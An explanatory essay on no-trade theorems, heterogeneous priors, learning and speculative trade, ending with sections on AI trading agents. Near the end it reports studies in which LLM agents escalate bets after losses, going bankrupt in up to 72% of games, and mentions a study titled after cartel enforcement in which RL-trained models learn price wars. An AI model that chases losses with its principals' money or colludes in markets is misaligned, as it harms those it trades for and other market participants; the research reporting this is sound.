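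However, agents with different priors may be unable to bet once they have made their observations. Hellman and Pintér also describe five states in which one agent learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and another learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The first agent starts with a probability of 1/6 for each of states 1 to 3 and 1/4 for each of states 4 and 5. The second starts with 1/5 for every state. Before observing anything, they could bet on {1, 2, 3}, which has a probability of 1/2 for the first agent and 3/5 for the second. After their observations, they can no longer bet. The first agent now considers all the remaining states equally likely, just as it would have if it had started with the second agent's prior. Their priors differed only on how likely the first agent was to make each observation, and this no longer affects its beliefs once it has made one.

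Small differences in priors also allow only small expected gains. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, defines a distance between the agents' beliefs and the nearest case with a common prior. If that distance is 0.01 and the largest payment in a bet is 100, it cannot be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain 1. The distance cannot grow as agents receive finer information. This fits Samet's picture, because finer information spreads out an agent's possible posteriors and so enlarges its set of priors.

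The converse theorem guarantees that a bet exists, assuming that agents can write any contract they like. That bet may depend on the agents' private observations, which no court or exchange could check. Agents without a common prior may therefore find no contract on offer that they would both accept.

### A share priced above what anyone would pay to keep it

Agents who can resell an asset can profit from one another's future opinions as well as from the asset itself. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, call behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share makes investors willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to keep it forever. They use a small example to show how different beliefs produce this behaviour.

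A share pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period. Two groups of investors, contrarians and trend followers, see the same dividends and agree that only the latest one helps to predict the next. Contrarians expect the next dividend to differ from the latest, while trend followers expect it to be the same.

| Latest dividend | Chance that the next is 1, for contrarians | Chance that the next is 1, for trend followers |
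|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Both groups are risk-neutral and value money next period at 0.75 of money now. Each group is rich enough to buy every share. Nobody can sell short, that is, borrow a share and sell it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price.

Let *v*₀ and *v*₁ be what a share is worth to a contrarian who must keep it for ever, after a dividend of 0 and of 1. Then

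*v*₀ = 0.75 × [1/2 × *v*₀ + 1/2 × (1 + *v*₁)]

*v*₁ = 0.75 × [2/3 × *v*₀ + 1/3 × (1 + *v*₁)],

which gives *v*₀ = 1.33 and *v*₁ = 1.22. The same calculation for trend followers gives 1.45 and 1.91. Since trend followers value the share more highly in both cases, it might seem that they would own all the shares and that the price would be 1.45 or 1.91.

But at those prices a contrarian has a better plan than keeping the share. It can buy at 1.45 after a dividend of 0, wait for the first dividend of 1, collect it, and sell to a trend follower at 1.91. A contrarian thinks this has an even chance of happening each period, so the plan is worth

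(0.375 + 0.375² + 0.375³ + …) × (1 + 1.91) = 0.6 × 2.91 = 1.75.

Contrarians therefore bid the price after a 0 up to at least 1.75. That makes the share more attractive to trend followers, who can now hold it while dividends last and sell it to contrarians for 1.75 when they stop. This raises its value to a trend follower after a 1 from 1.91 to 2.03. Contrarians will then pay 0.6 × 3.03 = 1.82, and the bidding continues in ever smaller steps. It settles where neither group would go higher:

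*p*₀ = 0.6 × (1 + *p*₁) and *p*₁ = (3*p*₀ + 9)/7,

so *p*₀ = 24/13, or about 1.85, and *p*₁ = 27/13, or about 2.08. A worked version of the model in QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles* also gives what the group that isn't buying would pay.

| | After a dividend of 0 | After a dividend of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a contrarian who keeps it for ever | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Worth to a trend follower who keeps it for ever | 1.45 | 1.91 |
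| Market price | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| Most a contrarian will pay, with resale | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| Most a trend follower will pay, with resale | 1.69 | 2.08 |
| Who holds the shares | Contrarians | Trend followers |

After a dividend of 0, the price is 27% above what even trend followers think the dividends are worth. The investors all know this. They agree on what the price will be after each dividend and disagree only about how likely each dividend is. All the shares change hands whenever the dividend switches. Contrarians expect a switch in four periods out of seven on average, and trend followers in two out of seven, so there is heavy trading whichever group is right. QuantEcon reports that the economist José Scheinkman considers the heavy trading a strength of the model, because famous bubbles also had high trading volume.

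In Tirole's example, two traders sold a share back and forth at ever higher prices, but the price could not stay above the value of the dividends because someone had to be the last buyer. Harrison and Kreps's premium can exist even when traders know the final date. When only one dividend is left, the right to resell is worthless. When two are left and the latest dividend was 0, a contrarian will pay 0.73 for the share, although the two dividends are worth 0.61 to it and 0.52 to a trend follower. It pays the extra because, if the next dividend is 1, it can then sell the share to a trend follower for more than it thinks the last dividend is worth.

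The size and direction of the premium depend heavily on the limits to trade. QuantEcon calculates that if neither group can afford all the shares, whichever group is more pessimistic at the time sets the price, which falls to 1 in both cases. This is below what either group would pay to keep the share, so disagreement can lower an asset's price as well as raise it. Without the ban on short sales, Harrison and Kreps's risk-neutral investors with unlimited money would place unlimited bets against each other. Harrison and Kreps think that speculation would still occur among risk-averse investors who could sell short, but would be harder to see.

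The investors are also certain of their probabilities. Over a hundred periods that each followed a dividend of 1, contrarians would expect about 33 dividends of 1 and trend followers 75, but neither group would revise its probabilities whatever the actual count. QuantEcon's *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* describes a later version of the model, by Morris, in which the investors update on the dividends they see. Whether their disagreement lasts is a separate question from whether it makes them trade.

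### Does common knowledge of rationality stop the trade?

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, call it a widely held misperception that the no-trade theorem needs a common prior. They argue that speculative trade is impossible even with different priors if the agents' rationality is common knowledge. Such trade becomes acceptable if at least one party assigns even a slight probability to the other being irrational.

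C and D both update by Bayes' rule and accept bets with a positive expected value. They can know this about each other, and they still bet. If rationality required only Bayesian updating and accepting such bets, this would contradict the converse theorem, so rationality must require more if both results are to hold.

The most likely resolution is that the two results assume different starting points. Hellman and Pintér cite Gizatulina and Hellman for the warning that no trade and no betting "are not exactly the same". In the converse theorem, the agents have nothing at stake when they receive their information, and then look for a bet. In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, they have already reached an ex ante efficient allocation. Agents with different priors can reach such an allocation only by betting first, and it would be irrational for them not to place a bet that both knew to be favourable.

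Suppose C and D could sign contracts before observing anything, including contracts that depend on what they later observe. Each would bet until its wealth or its dislike of risk stopped it. As in Milgrom and Stokey's proof, the original contract could have included any later trade that both would accept whatever they had observed, so no such trade would be left to make.

This holds even if C and D interpret signals differently. Milgrom and Stokey needed traders to interpret signals the same way because the traders' earlier contracts might not have covered the signals. If the contracts do cover them, even Morris's Alice and Bob, who disagree about how often Alice's signal is right, will bet before the signal arrives and have no reason to trade afterwards.

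On this reading, rational agents with different priors trade only once, at the start, so their priors alone don't explain a steady flow of speculative trade. Missing contracts may explain it. Harrison and Kreps note that if investors could buy and sell claims on every contingency without restriction, they would be content with their initial positions, and reopening the market would make no difference. The contrarians and trend followers in their model trade repeatedly because they can trade only the share itself and cannot sell it short.

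Doubt about the other side's rationality may also explain speculative trade. If a counterparty might be trading by mistake, its offer is weaker evidence that it has private information, just as an offer to sell is less worrying when the seller may simply need cash. *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (Neeman, 1996) shows that Milgrom and Stokey's original no-trade theorem can also fail when traders have such doubts.

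### When someone can verify the value

Different priors don't make trade possible with an agent who always knows what the security is worth, because that agent accepts only trades that favour it and the other side is certain to lose. Galanis asks how much weaker this knowledge can be and still prevent trade, whatever the agents' priors.

Galanis's answer is a condition called threshold verifiability. A security satisfies it if, for some value *x*, some agent would know that the security is worth less than *x* after one possible observation and more than *x* after another. The agent need not know either in the true state. Galanis proves that such a security allows no "common knowledge trade" under any priors. For securities that pay a different amount in every state, he also proves the converse, that agents trade under some priors if the condition fails.

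The proof is that an agent who sometimes knows the value is below *x* and sometimes knows it is above *x* must value the security differently in the two cases, so its valuation is not common knowledge. Galanis defines common knowledge trade as trade in which the agents' exact valuations differ and are common knowledge, so such trade cannot occur here.

That definition requires much more than agreement on a price. For example, an expert might test an oil well and learn whether it is poor (worth 0 or 1) or promising (worth 2 or 10). The expert values a poor well at 0.5 and, because it doubts that promising wells often pay off, a promising one at 3. An investor who has not seen the test result gives the well an even chance of being worth 10 and considers 0, 1 and 2 equally likely otherwise, so it values the well at 5.5. At a price of 4, the expert will sell whatever the result and the investor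 will buy, and each can know this about the other. The well is threshold verifiable, with any *x* between 1 and 2. There is still no common knowledge trade in Galanis's sense, because the investor cannot tell whether the expert values the well at 0.5 or at 3. Galanis acknowledges that Samet's definition requires only positive expected gains.

If the expert had to announce its valuation first, an announcement of 0.5 would end the trade, because it would reveal that the well is poor and the investor would also value it at 0.5. If the expert announced 3, the investor would value the well at 8, and the two could trade at any price between 3 and 8.

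Announcements can also allow trade that verification had prevented. Galanis adds a fifth state to the example of C and D, in which the security pays 5 and C would know it. There is then no common knowledge trade. But if C announces any value other than 5, D can rule out the fifth state, leaving the four states in which they disagree permanently. Verification stops trade in such a sequence only if an agent still has its knowledge after the announcements have stopped changing anyone's beliefs.

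The condition seems most useful for explaining why some securities exist. Galanis gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay a high yield, but whose investors lose all their capital if a specified disaster, such as a hurricane, occurs before the bonds mature. Investors can buy them because everyone knows that no scientist can predict the hurricane with certainty.

### Agents who are unsure of their own probabilities

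So far, each agent has had a precise probability for every event. An agent that faces ambiguity has a set of probabilities and does not know which is right. In a common model of ambiguity aversion, due to Gilboa and Schmeidler, the agent judges each bet by its lowest expected value over that set.

Suppose the buyer of the rain contract thinks the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the seller thinks it is between 0.3 and 0.6. Each judges the trade by its own worst case, so the buyer will only pay less than 0.5 and the seller will only accept more than 0.6. They don't trade, although the midpoints of their ranges are 0.2 apart. If the ranges had the same midpoints but were narrower, at 0.6 to 0.7 for the buyer and 0.4 to 0.5 for the seller, they could trade at any price between 0.5 and 0.6.

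In general, ambiguity-averse agents who start from riskless positions will not bet if their sets of probabilities share at least one member. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, credit this result to Billot and colleagues. It applies to bets that agents make before they receive private information. The condition for no trade is much easier to meet than the converse theorem suggests, because two agents with vague beliefs can disagree considerably and still share a probability.

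Kajii and Ui show that after private information arrives, the result depends on how agents update a set of probabilities. If they apply Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, agents who share the set will not bet. If they keep only the prior that made their observation most likely, they might. For example, let two agents share these two priors over four states:

| State | Prior *p* | Prior *q* | Payment to the buyer |
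|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −1 |

The buyer learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. It keeps *p* if it observes {1, 2} and *q* if it observes {3, 4}, and it expects to gain 0.33 in both cases. The seller learns whether the state is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. It keeps *p* if it observes {1, 3} and *q* if it observes {2, 4}, and it expects to gain 0.73 from taking the opposite side. If the seller had kept both priors, it would have refused the bet, because after {1, 3} its expected loss under *q* is 1.67. Two agents that start with the same uncertainty can therefore bet against each other because each has discarded the prior that would have led it to refuse.

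The requirement of riskless starting positions also matters because agents already exposed to an ambiguous event may want to trade even if they share a set of priors. Such a trade can reduce the ambiguity for both. Kajii and Ui say it should not count as purely speculative.

### Bets between agents who hide their priors

Even when two agents have precise and different priors, they may not know each other's. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) studies what they can agree on in that case. In its model, learning the other agent's prior would not change either agent's beliefs about the event. This is incompatible with a common prior. Suppose one agent's probability is 0.7 and the other's is 0.4. Under a common prior, the probability given both agents' beliefs would have to be 0.7, because the first agent learns nothing from the second, and also 0.4, because the second learns nothing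 from the first.

A hidden prior is therefore different from hidden evidence. The buyer of the rain contract has no reason to take the seller's willingness to trade as evidence that rain is less likely. But the buyer doesn't know how low a price the seller would accept, and each side has a reason to conceal how keen it is to trade.

Suppose the seller thinks the probability of rain is 0.4 and knows only that the buyer's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller can make one final offer, at a price *P*, for a contract that pays 1 if it rains, it expects to gain (*P* − 0.4) × (1 − *P*), which is greatest at *P* = 0.7. A buyer whose probability is 0.65 will refuse that price, although both would have expected to gain from trading at 0.5. Half of the buyers who think rain is more likely than the seller does will refuse the offer.

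Eliaz and Spiegler study bets whose outcomes the parties can manipulate, a possibility that also limits the stakes. Two partners might bet on whether they complete a project that requires effort from both. If the project is worthwhile, each partner loses 1 by shirking. A partner will therefore shirk if the bet pays them over 1 more for failure than for success, and the project will fail even if it is worthwhile. The stake can therefore be at most 1. If the partners' priors that the project is worthwhile are 0.7 and 0.4, their combined expected gain from betting is at most (0.7 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.3. Without manipulation, two risk-neutral partners would raise the stake without limit.

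Eliaz and Spiegler show that, when the best available bet leaves the partners' actions unchanged, agreeing on it is equivalent to dissolving a partnership. The bet is an asset that both partly own at first, and it should go to whoever is more optimistic about it. Their shares depend on what it would cost each of them to manipulate the outcome. The more equal these costs are, the wider the range of circumstances in which some bargaining procedure can achieve all the gains from betting. When the costs are very unequal, the problem resembles the one between the seller and buyer of the rain contract, in which concealment prevents some of the bets.

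### Disagreement and private information together

Agents usually have both different priors and different information. In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Gagnon-Bartsch separates the two by asking what would happen if the traders swapped their information. If different priors are the reason for trade, a trade in the same direction can still benefit both sides after the swap. Trade in the opposite direction is never acceptable to both, provided the traders take full advantage of their disagreement.

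C and D behave as this predicts. Their priors alone determine who buys. If they swapped observations, C would still value the security at −1/3 in every case and D at 1/3, so D would still buy from C.

Private information can still get in the way of the trade. According to an earlier version of *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, models with different priors predict that it often does so just as it does under a common prior. In the rain bet, suppose the buyer thinks there is a chance *r* that the seller has already seen a perfect forecast. An informed seller offers the contract only if it will stay dry, so when the buyer receives an offer, its probability of rain falls from 0.7 to

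0.7 × (1 − *r*) / (1 − 0.7*r*).

This stays above the price of 0.55 as long as *r* is below about 48%. If both agents had started at 0.5 and the price were 0.5, any chance of an informed seller would have put the buyer off. A difference in priors therefore allows trade despite some suspicion that the seller is informed, but the trade stops once that suspicion is strong enough to cancel the buyer's expected gain.

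An experimenter who controls what two agents observe can also investigate why they trade by swapping their information and seeing whether the buyer becomes the seller. If it does, different priors are a poor explanation. Gagnon-Bartsch notes that failing to account for what others know can produce trading patterns that different priors cannot. For instance, an agent that simply acts on its own good news will buy when it has that news and sell when the other agent has it.

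## The case that learning brings trade to an end

The buyer and seller of the rain contract both expect to gain, but at most one can be right. If they make the same bet every Saturday, the one that is wrong will lose money on average and can discover this from its own results. Fudenberg and Levine turn this observation into a no-trade theorem that assumes neither a common prior nor common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade.

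Suppose the price stays at 0.55 and the true probability of rain is 0.5 every Saturday, whatever the weather was the week before. The buyer starts with a forecast of 0.7, which it holds as firmly as if it had already seen seven wet Saturdays and three dry ones. After *n* more Saturdays, half of them wet, its forecast is

(7 + 0.5*n*) / (10 + *n*).

The buyer's forecast falls to 0.55 when *n* is 30. The buyer then stops, having lost about 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If it had given its first forecast the weight of 100 past Saturdays, it would have kept buying for 300 weeks and lost 15.

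An agent with no forecast of rain would also stop buying. For example, a reinforcement learner might store only an estimate of what buying earns, which starts at +0.15 and moves 5% of the way towards each new result. After *n* purchases, the estimate averages −0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ, which drops below zero after about 27 purchases.

The two agents could trade for longer by changing the price. By week 30, a seller who started at 0.4 and held that forecast as firmly as the buyer held theirs would be at 0.475, so both would accept a price of 0.51. The buyer would then lose only 0.01 a week and wouldn't stop until about week 190. A price closer to the true probability reduces the losing side's weekly loss but makes the trade last longer. The extra 160 weeks cost the buyer another 1.6, slightly more than the first 30 did. At a price of exactly 0.5, neither side loses money on average, so only a dislike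 of risk gives them a reason to stop.

### A market that meets again and again

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, each trader receives some private information every period and then chooses from a finite list of actions, such as orders to buy or sell. The state, which consists of everyone's private information, varies independently from one period to the next. Its probabilities are fixed, but the traders don't know them and may never see the full state, even afterwards. The model has four main conditions:

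- Every trader is strictly risk-averse.
- A trader can always choose not to trade, and then keeps what it started with whatever the others do.
- The starting allocation is ex ante efficient under the true probabilities.
- Each trader observes enough to work out what it would have had if it hadn't traded.

Milgrom and Stokey use the traders' own priors instead of the true probabilities, so their theorem allows an initial bet between agents who disagree about rain. Fudenberg and Levine don't count a bet as an improvement if it appeals to both agents only because one of them is mistaken, so their theorem can rule out such a bet.

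The fourth condition can fail in complicated markets. A trader who sells some shares early in a long series of trades, and never looks up their later price, may not know whether keeping them would have been better.

If trade continues, at least one agent must be doing worse on average than it would by abstaining, because trade cannot improve on an efficient allocation for some agents without hurting others. That agent can see how it would have done by abstaining, so it will eventually abstain. Strict risk aversion rules out the remaining possibility, that agents trade forever at fair prices, because each would be bearing risk for no gain.

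### Two theorems about the long run

Fudenberg and Levine prove the result twice because learning can end in different ways. The first theorem assumes that behaviour settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each trader does what is best given its beliefs, and what it observes matches what it expected. A trader can still be wrong about things it never observes, such as the probability of a state or the reasons for another trader's orders. But it cannot be wrong about whether its own trades beat abstaining, because it sees both payoffs.

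The theorem allows for traders who still make small errors. In an ε-self-confirming equilibrium, no trader believes it could gain more than ε by acting differently, so each trader's true average payoff is at most ε below what it would get by abstaining. In the limit as ε goes to zero, only the starting allocation gives every trader this much, so the probability of trade also goes to zero.

But learning need not settle down. The players in Li and Deng's model, for example, can keep changing their strategies indefinitely. The second theorem covers such cases because it is stated only in terms of how often each combination of actions occurs over a long period. Fudenberg and Levine call these frequencies an ε-marginal best response distribution if every trader earns within ε of what it would have earned from its best response to the others' average behaviour. "Marginal" means that this comparison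 ignores any correlation between the others' actions and the trader's own.

A trader can always abstain, and abstaining gives the same payoff whatever the others do. A trader that comes within ε of its best response therefore gets at most ε less than it would by abstaining, and trade dies out as before. Some learning procedures achieve this even if a trader observes only its own actions and payoffs, so the second theorem doesn't need the fourth condition. Levine and Fudenberg report in *Learning and Equilibrium* that fairly simple rules do well on worst-case payoffs when agents see their opponents' strategies after each round.

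Neither theorem requires the traders to agree about anything by the end. The buyer of the rain contract stops buying once its forecast falls below 0.55, even if the seller's forecast is still well below that.

Fudenberg and Levine conclude that trade based on information can occur in real markets only if something else is present first, such as a need to rebalance portfolios, enjoyment of betting, or irrational noise traders. Traders can then profit from information as well.

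### Can different priors survive the bets they cause?

Economists sometimes assume that agents with permanently different priors are in a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then knows how the others behave and responds as well as it can, but the agents disagree about the probabilities of underlying events. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, argue that learning rarely leads to such an equilibrium, because observations that are enough to teach agents how others behave also tend to correct their beliefs about events.

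One of their examples has three players. The first sees whether the state is L or R, which are equally likely, and always chooses the matching action. The other two can each take a safe payoff of 0.75 or gamble. One gamble pays 1 if the first player chooses L and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 1 if the first player chooses R. If one player thinks L has probability 0.9 and the other thinks R does, both gamble and expect 0.9. But both can see that the first player chooses L only half the time. Each gamble pays 0.5 on average, so both switch to the safe payoff.

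Harrison and Kreps's investors would face the same pressure if they could learn. Suppose the trend followers have the right probabilities. After a dividend of 0, contrarians pay 1.85 for a share worth 1.69 on average, counting the next dividend and the resale price. They lose an average of 0.16 each time, and keep buying only because their beliefs are fixed in the model.

Dekel and colleagues also construct a case in which disagreement lasts forever. Two players are each certain that they are playing a different game, and the actions they choose pay zero in both games, so neither sees any evidence against its belief. In a bet, however, the payments depend on who is right, so agents who see what they win and lose get evidence that ends the betting. If they see nothing, not even their own payoffs, any beliefs can last.

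Refusing to bet, on the other hand, can preserve a mistaken belief. In another of their examples, an action gains 2 in one case and loses 1 in the other, so an agent that puts the chance of the bad case above 2/3 stays out. If it can see the outcome only by taking part, it never learns that the action would have paid. Learning from payoffs therefore corrects excessive optimism about a bet more reliably than excessive pessimism. It can also lead an agent to abandon a good bet. The seller of the rain contract gains 0.05 a week on average at a price of 0.55, but it may give up before finding this out if the first few Saturdays are wet.

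Dekel and colleagues think that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they object to combining lasting disagreement about events with perfect knowledge of how others behave. They accept that agents might reach such a position by deliberation instead of experience, but doubt that this is practical, because working out an equilibrium can take so much computation and information.

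### People learning not to trade

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, tested whether people learn to stop trading. An asset was worth between 0 and 100 pence, the sum of two clues plus random noise. In each session, eight people first practised predicting the value for 30 rounds. They then had 30 rounds in which to trade, with four people seeing one clue and four seeing the other. Everyone named a price at which they would buy and another at which they would sell, and two people traded if one's buying price was above the other's selling price. After each round, they saw the true value and their own profit.

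Some markets were zero-sum, so the theory predicts no trade in them. In others, both sides of every trade received a bonus of 5 pence, which gave them a reason to trade.

| Market | Pairs who traded, rounds 1–5 | Pairs who traded, rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, zero-sum | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, with bonus | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Much noise, zero-sum | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Much noise, with bonus | 25.7% | 19.5% |
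| Much noise, zero-sum, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Much noise, zero-sum, only one side sees both clues | 23.5% | 11.5% |

The zero-sum markets began much like the ones with a bonus, so people hadn't worked out in advance that they shouldn't trade. Where there was little noise, trade then fell by three quarters as people gained experience, largely through losses. After a losing round in this market, people widened the gap between their buying and selling prices by about 10 pence more than after a round without trade. After a profitable round, they widened it by only about 3 pence.

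After Angrisani and colleagues accounted for each person's gains and losses, the gap still grew by about 16 pence over the 30 rounds, perhaps because people watched others lose or thought the problem through.

The noisy markets are weaker evidence, because by the end trade was as common with the bonus as without it. Trade was clearly rarer in the zero-sum version only when the two clues differed widely. Noise of up to 20 pence in either direction makes it easy to blame a loss on bad luck. Even when everyone had the same information, about 11% of pairs still traded at the end, which Angrisani and colleagues attribute to boredom, experimentation, or disagreement about what the clues meant. Trade for such reasons wouldn't stop just because people had learned to allow for what others know.

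### Slow feedback and one-off events

Both theorems describe the long run, but neither gives its length. Learning removes large errors quickly but can leave small ones in place for years. In the rain bet, the buyer's average loss of 0.05 is small compared with the typical swing of 0.5 in each result. If the buyer waited until its average loss was twice the standard error, it would need about 400 Saturdays, or nearly eight years. If the true probability were 0.3, its average loss would be 0.25 and it would need only about 14 Saturdays.

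A bet on a single election gives each side one result, and only after the trade is over. The theorems don't rule out such a bet. If the state is fixed from the start, as in one version of Dekel and colleagues' model, agents learn about that state but not about how likely the alternatives were.

An agent that makes many unrelated one-off bets can still learn from them, because its method of forecasting is the same each time. After a hundred bets on different elections, lawsuits and product launches, it can check whether it has made money overall. But the theorems assume fixed probabilities, so this works only if past bets resemble future ones. An agent that has lost on elections may reasonably think it will do better on lawsuits, or against a different opponent. New subjects can therefore bring new trade even among agents who have learned not to bet on the old ones.

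### Trading to find out one's own skill

In Lubensky and Smith's model, trade never ends even though all agents are fully rational and share a common prior. Agents don't know how good they are at judging an asset and can find out only by trading. In the worked example, new agents arrive each period, half skilled and half unskilled, and each stays for two periods. The asset's value is the sum of two parts, and each agent in a pair receives a signal about a different part. A skilled agent's signal is always right about whether the part it covers is likely to be high or low, while an unskilled agent's is pure noise. If one agent wants to buy and the other to sell, they trade, and then both see what each part was worth.

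All newcomers trade. Those whose part of the asset turns out as their signal suggested become more confident in their skill and trade again in their second period, while the others drop out. Signals prove right 80% of the time for skilled agents and 50% of the time for unskilled ones, so experienced traders are more likely than average to be skilled. They raise the skilled share of everyone willing to trade from 50% to 83/160, or about 52%.

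An agent's expected profit from a trade is one third of the difference between its own probability of being skilled and this share. A newcomer therefore expects to lose

(1/3) × (83/160 − 1/2) = 1/160

on its first trade. If the result is favourable, which has a probability of 13/20, its probability of being skilled rises to 8/13. It then expects to gain (1/3) × (8/13 − 83/160) = 67/2080 on a second trade, and has a 20/67 chance of finding a partner. Seen from the first trade, this second one is worth

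13/20 × 20/67 × 67/2080 = 1/160,

which exactly covers the initial loss.

If the market were about to close, nobody would trade. Only agents who thought themselves better than the average participant would want to trade. The least confident would leave, which would raise the average and drive out the next least confident, until no one was left. In the continuing market, about 18% of agents trade each period. In any one period, newcomers look like noise traders because they accept trades on which they expect to lose. Only experienced traders speculate in the strict sense, since they trade purely to profit from their signals.

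Fudenberg and Levine's result doesn't apply to Lubensky and Smith's market because new agents, who don't yet know their own skill, keep replacing those who leave. In a fixed group, each trader would eventually know its own skill and have no reason to pay to learn about it. The new agents break even over their lifetimes, so long-run losses don't drive them out.

Such a market is fragile, however. In a zero-sum market, newcomers as a group can do no better than break even, so any trading fee would make entry unprofitable unless the market also contained hedgers for them to profit from. Lubensky and Smith also note that nobody trading is an equilibrium.

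The model assumes that traders can find out how skilled they are only by trading. Developers of AI agents can often test an agent on past data or in a simulated market instead. These tests are imperfect. A language model may have seen the outcomes of past events in training, which makes its forecasts of those events look better than they should. But where good tests exist, an AI agent has less reason than a human novice to pay for experience in a real market.

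### Which AI agents would stop trading

Fudenberg and Levine's argument applies to an agent that changes its behavior after losses, sometimes tries abstaining or can work out the payoff from abstaining, and remembers enough results to tell a bad bet from bad luck. Agents trained on their payoffs meet the first requirement by design, but they don't always meet the second.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied Q-learners, which store an estimated value for each action, and LLMs trained by reinforcement learning. Their trading market includes noise traders, so informed agents have a reason to stay in it. The Q-learners stopped placing aggressive orders after noise made those orders look bad, and each traded less than would have been most profitable for it. In a zero-sum market, this bias would help to end trade, because an agent that stopped trading after a few unlucky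 results would no longer get the results that might correct its estimates.

Tran and Yu found a different weakness in the trained LLMs, in a market where agents set prices. Starting a price war would have been profitable because it would have deterred a rival that kept undercutting the models, but they rarely tried it and so never learned it. An LLM that almost never abstains during training might fail to learn abstention for the same reason. A developer could force it to abstain some of the time. When Tran and Yu forced the models to start price wars during training, the models learned to start them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where they had been forced to.

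An LLM agent whose weights are fixed can learn only from what is in its context. Tran and Yu's untrained LLMs saw the last 30 periods and a note they had written to themselves. Thirty periods is a short record for judging a bet priced close to the true probability. If the true probability of rain is 0.5, buying at 0.55 would be profitable in about 29% of 30-week stretches but only about 2% of 400-week ones. An agent that judged the bet by the last 30 Saturdays alone would keep returning to it. Keeping a running total of profits in the note would solve this if the agent kept it accurately and paid attention to it.

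Some LLM agents stay out of a market without having lost anything. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.2 could recall their earlier actions and what they had seen of the market. In pilot runs, agents assigned a low risk tolerance rarely traded and put most of their money elsewhere. The experimenter removed them to study active traders, so the main experiment doesn't show how often such agents would abstain if left to choose.

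Other models respond to losses by betting more. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs $100 and a slot machine that lost 10% of each bet on average. The models could stop at any time. With a fixed bet of $10, between 0 and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, the range was 5% to 72%. After a single loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58%, whereas the people in Angrisani and colleagues' experiment became more cautious after losing. All six models are small or now outdated, so these rates may not carry over to current models. An instruction to maximise expected value reduced the difference between fixed and chosen bets in every model that had one, but an instruction to maximise the final balance did not.

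If an agent's context restarts every day and it keeps no notes, it makes the same mistaken forecast each day. It resembles Lubensky and Smith's newcomers, except that it can't carry forward anything it learns from its losses. Its developer can still see the account, and can retrain the agent or stop funding it. The developer's learning may then end the trade, and how soon depends on how often the developer checks the results and how large a loss it will tolerate.

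## The case that limited reasoning is enough for trade

In the four-state example, B's offer to sell at 0.4 fails because A works out what the offer implies. Suppose instead that A takes the offer at face value. Whatever A observes, it gives the contract a 1/2 chance of paying, so it is always willing to buy. B sells in every state except the fourth. A gains 0.6 in state 1 and loses 0.4 in states 2 and 3, so over the four states it loses 0.05 on average and B gains the same amount. They trade despite their common prior because A doesn't take the further step of inferring what B knows from the offer.

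A is making a mistake by the standard of its own prior. Other limits on reasoning can also lead agents with a common prior to trade, but they don't always mean that one side is making a mistake.

### Doubting that the other side is rational

An agent that reasons perfectly may still trade if it thinks the other side might make a mistake. Neeman imagines a trader who reads the news on the way to work and places sensible orders at nine o'clock. If the trader is late, a junior colleague may buy an asset that the trader would have sold. In Neeman's model, such doubts are enough to produce trade between agents who share a prior and update by Bayes' rule.

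Neeman's proof uses the same logic as the following case, in which two agents can trade a contract at a fixed price.

| State | Prior probability | Buyer's average gain | Buyer should | Seller should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.04 | +1,000 | Accept | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.04 | −1,000 | Refuse | Accept |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

The buyer learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the seller learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If neither ever errs, they trade only in state 1, where the contract is worth its price on average, so neither expects to gain. Neeman proves more generally that if two agents with a common prior start from an efficient allocation, are certain to act rationally and know each other's strategies, neither can strictly prefer to trade. Unlike Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, this result doesn't require the trade to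 be common knowledge.

Now suppose that an agent that should refuse accepts by mistake 1% of the time. A buyer that observes {1, 2} gives state 2 a probability of 0.04/0.94. In that state, it has a 1% chance of getting the contract for 1,000 less than it is worth. Accepting therefore has an expected gain of

(0.04/0.94) × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.43.

The seller expects the same gain after observing {1, 3}, so both now strictly prefer to accept.

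Their willingness to trade is almost common knowledge. An agent *p*-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least *p*. The event is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone does, and so on without end. In state 1, each agent assigns state 1 a probability of 0.90/0.94, or about 0.957. Each holds this belief whenever the state is 1, so each also assigns a probability of about 0.957 to the other holding it, and so on for beliefs about beliefs at every level. Their rationality and willingness to trade are therefore common 0.95-belief.

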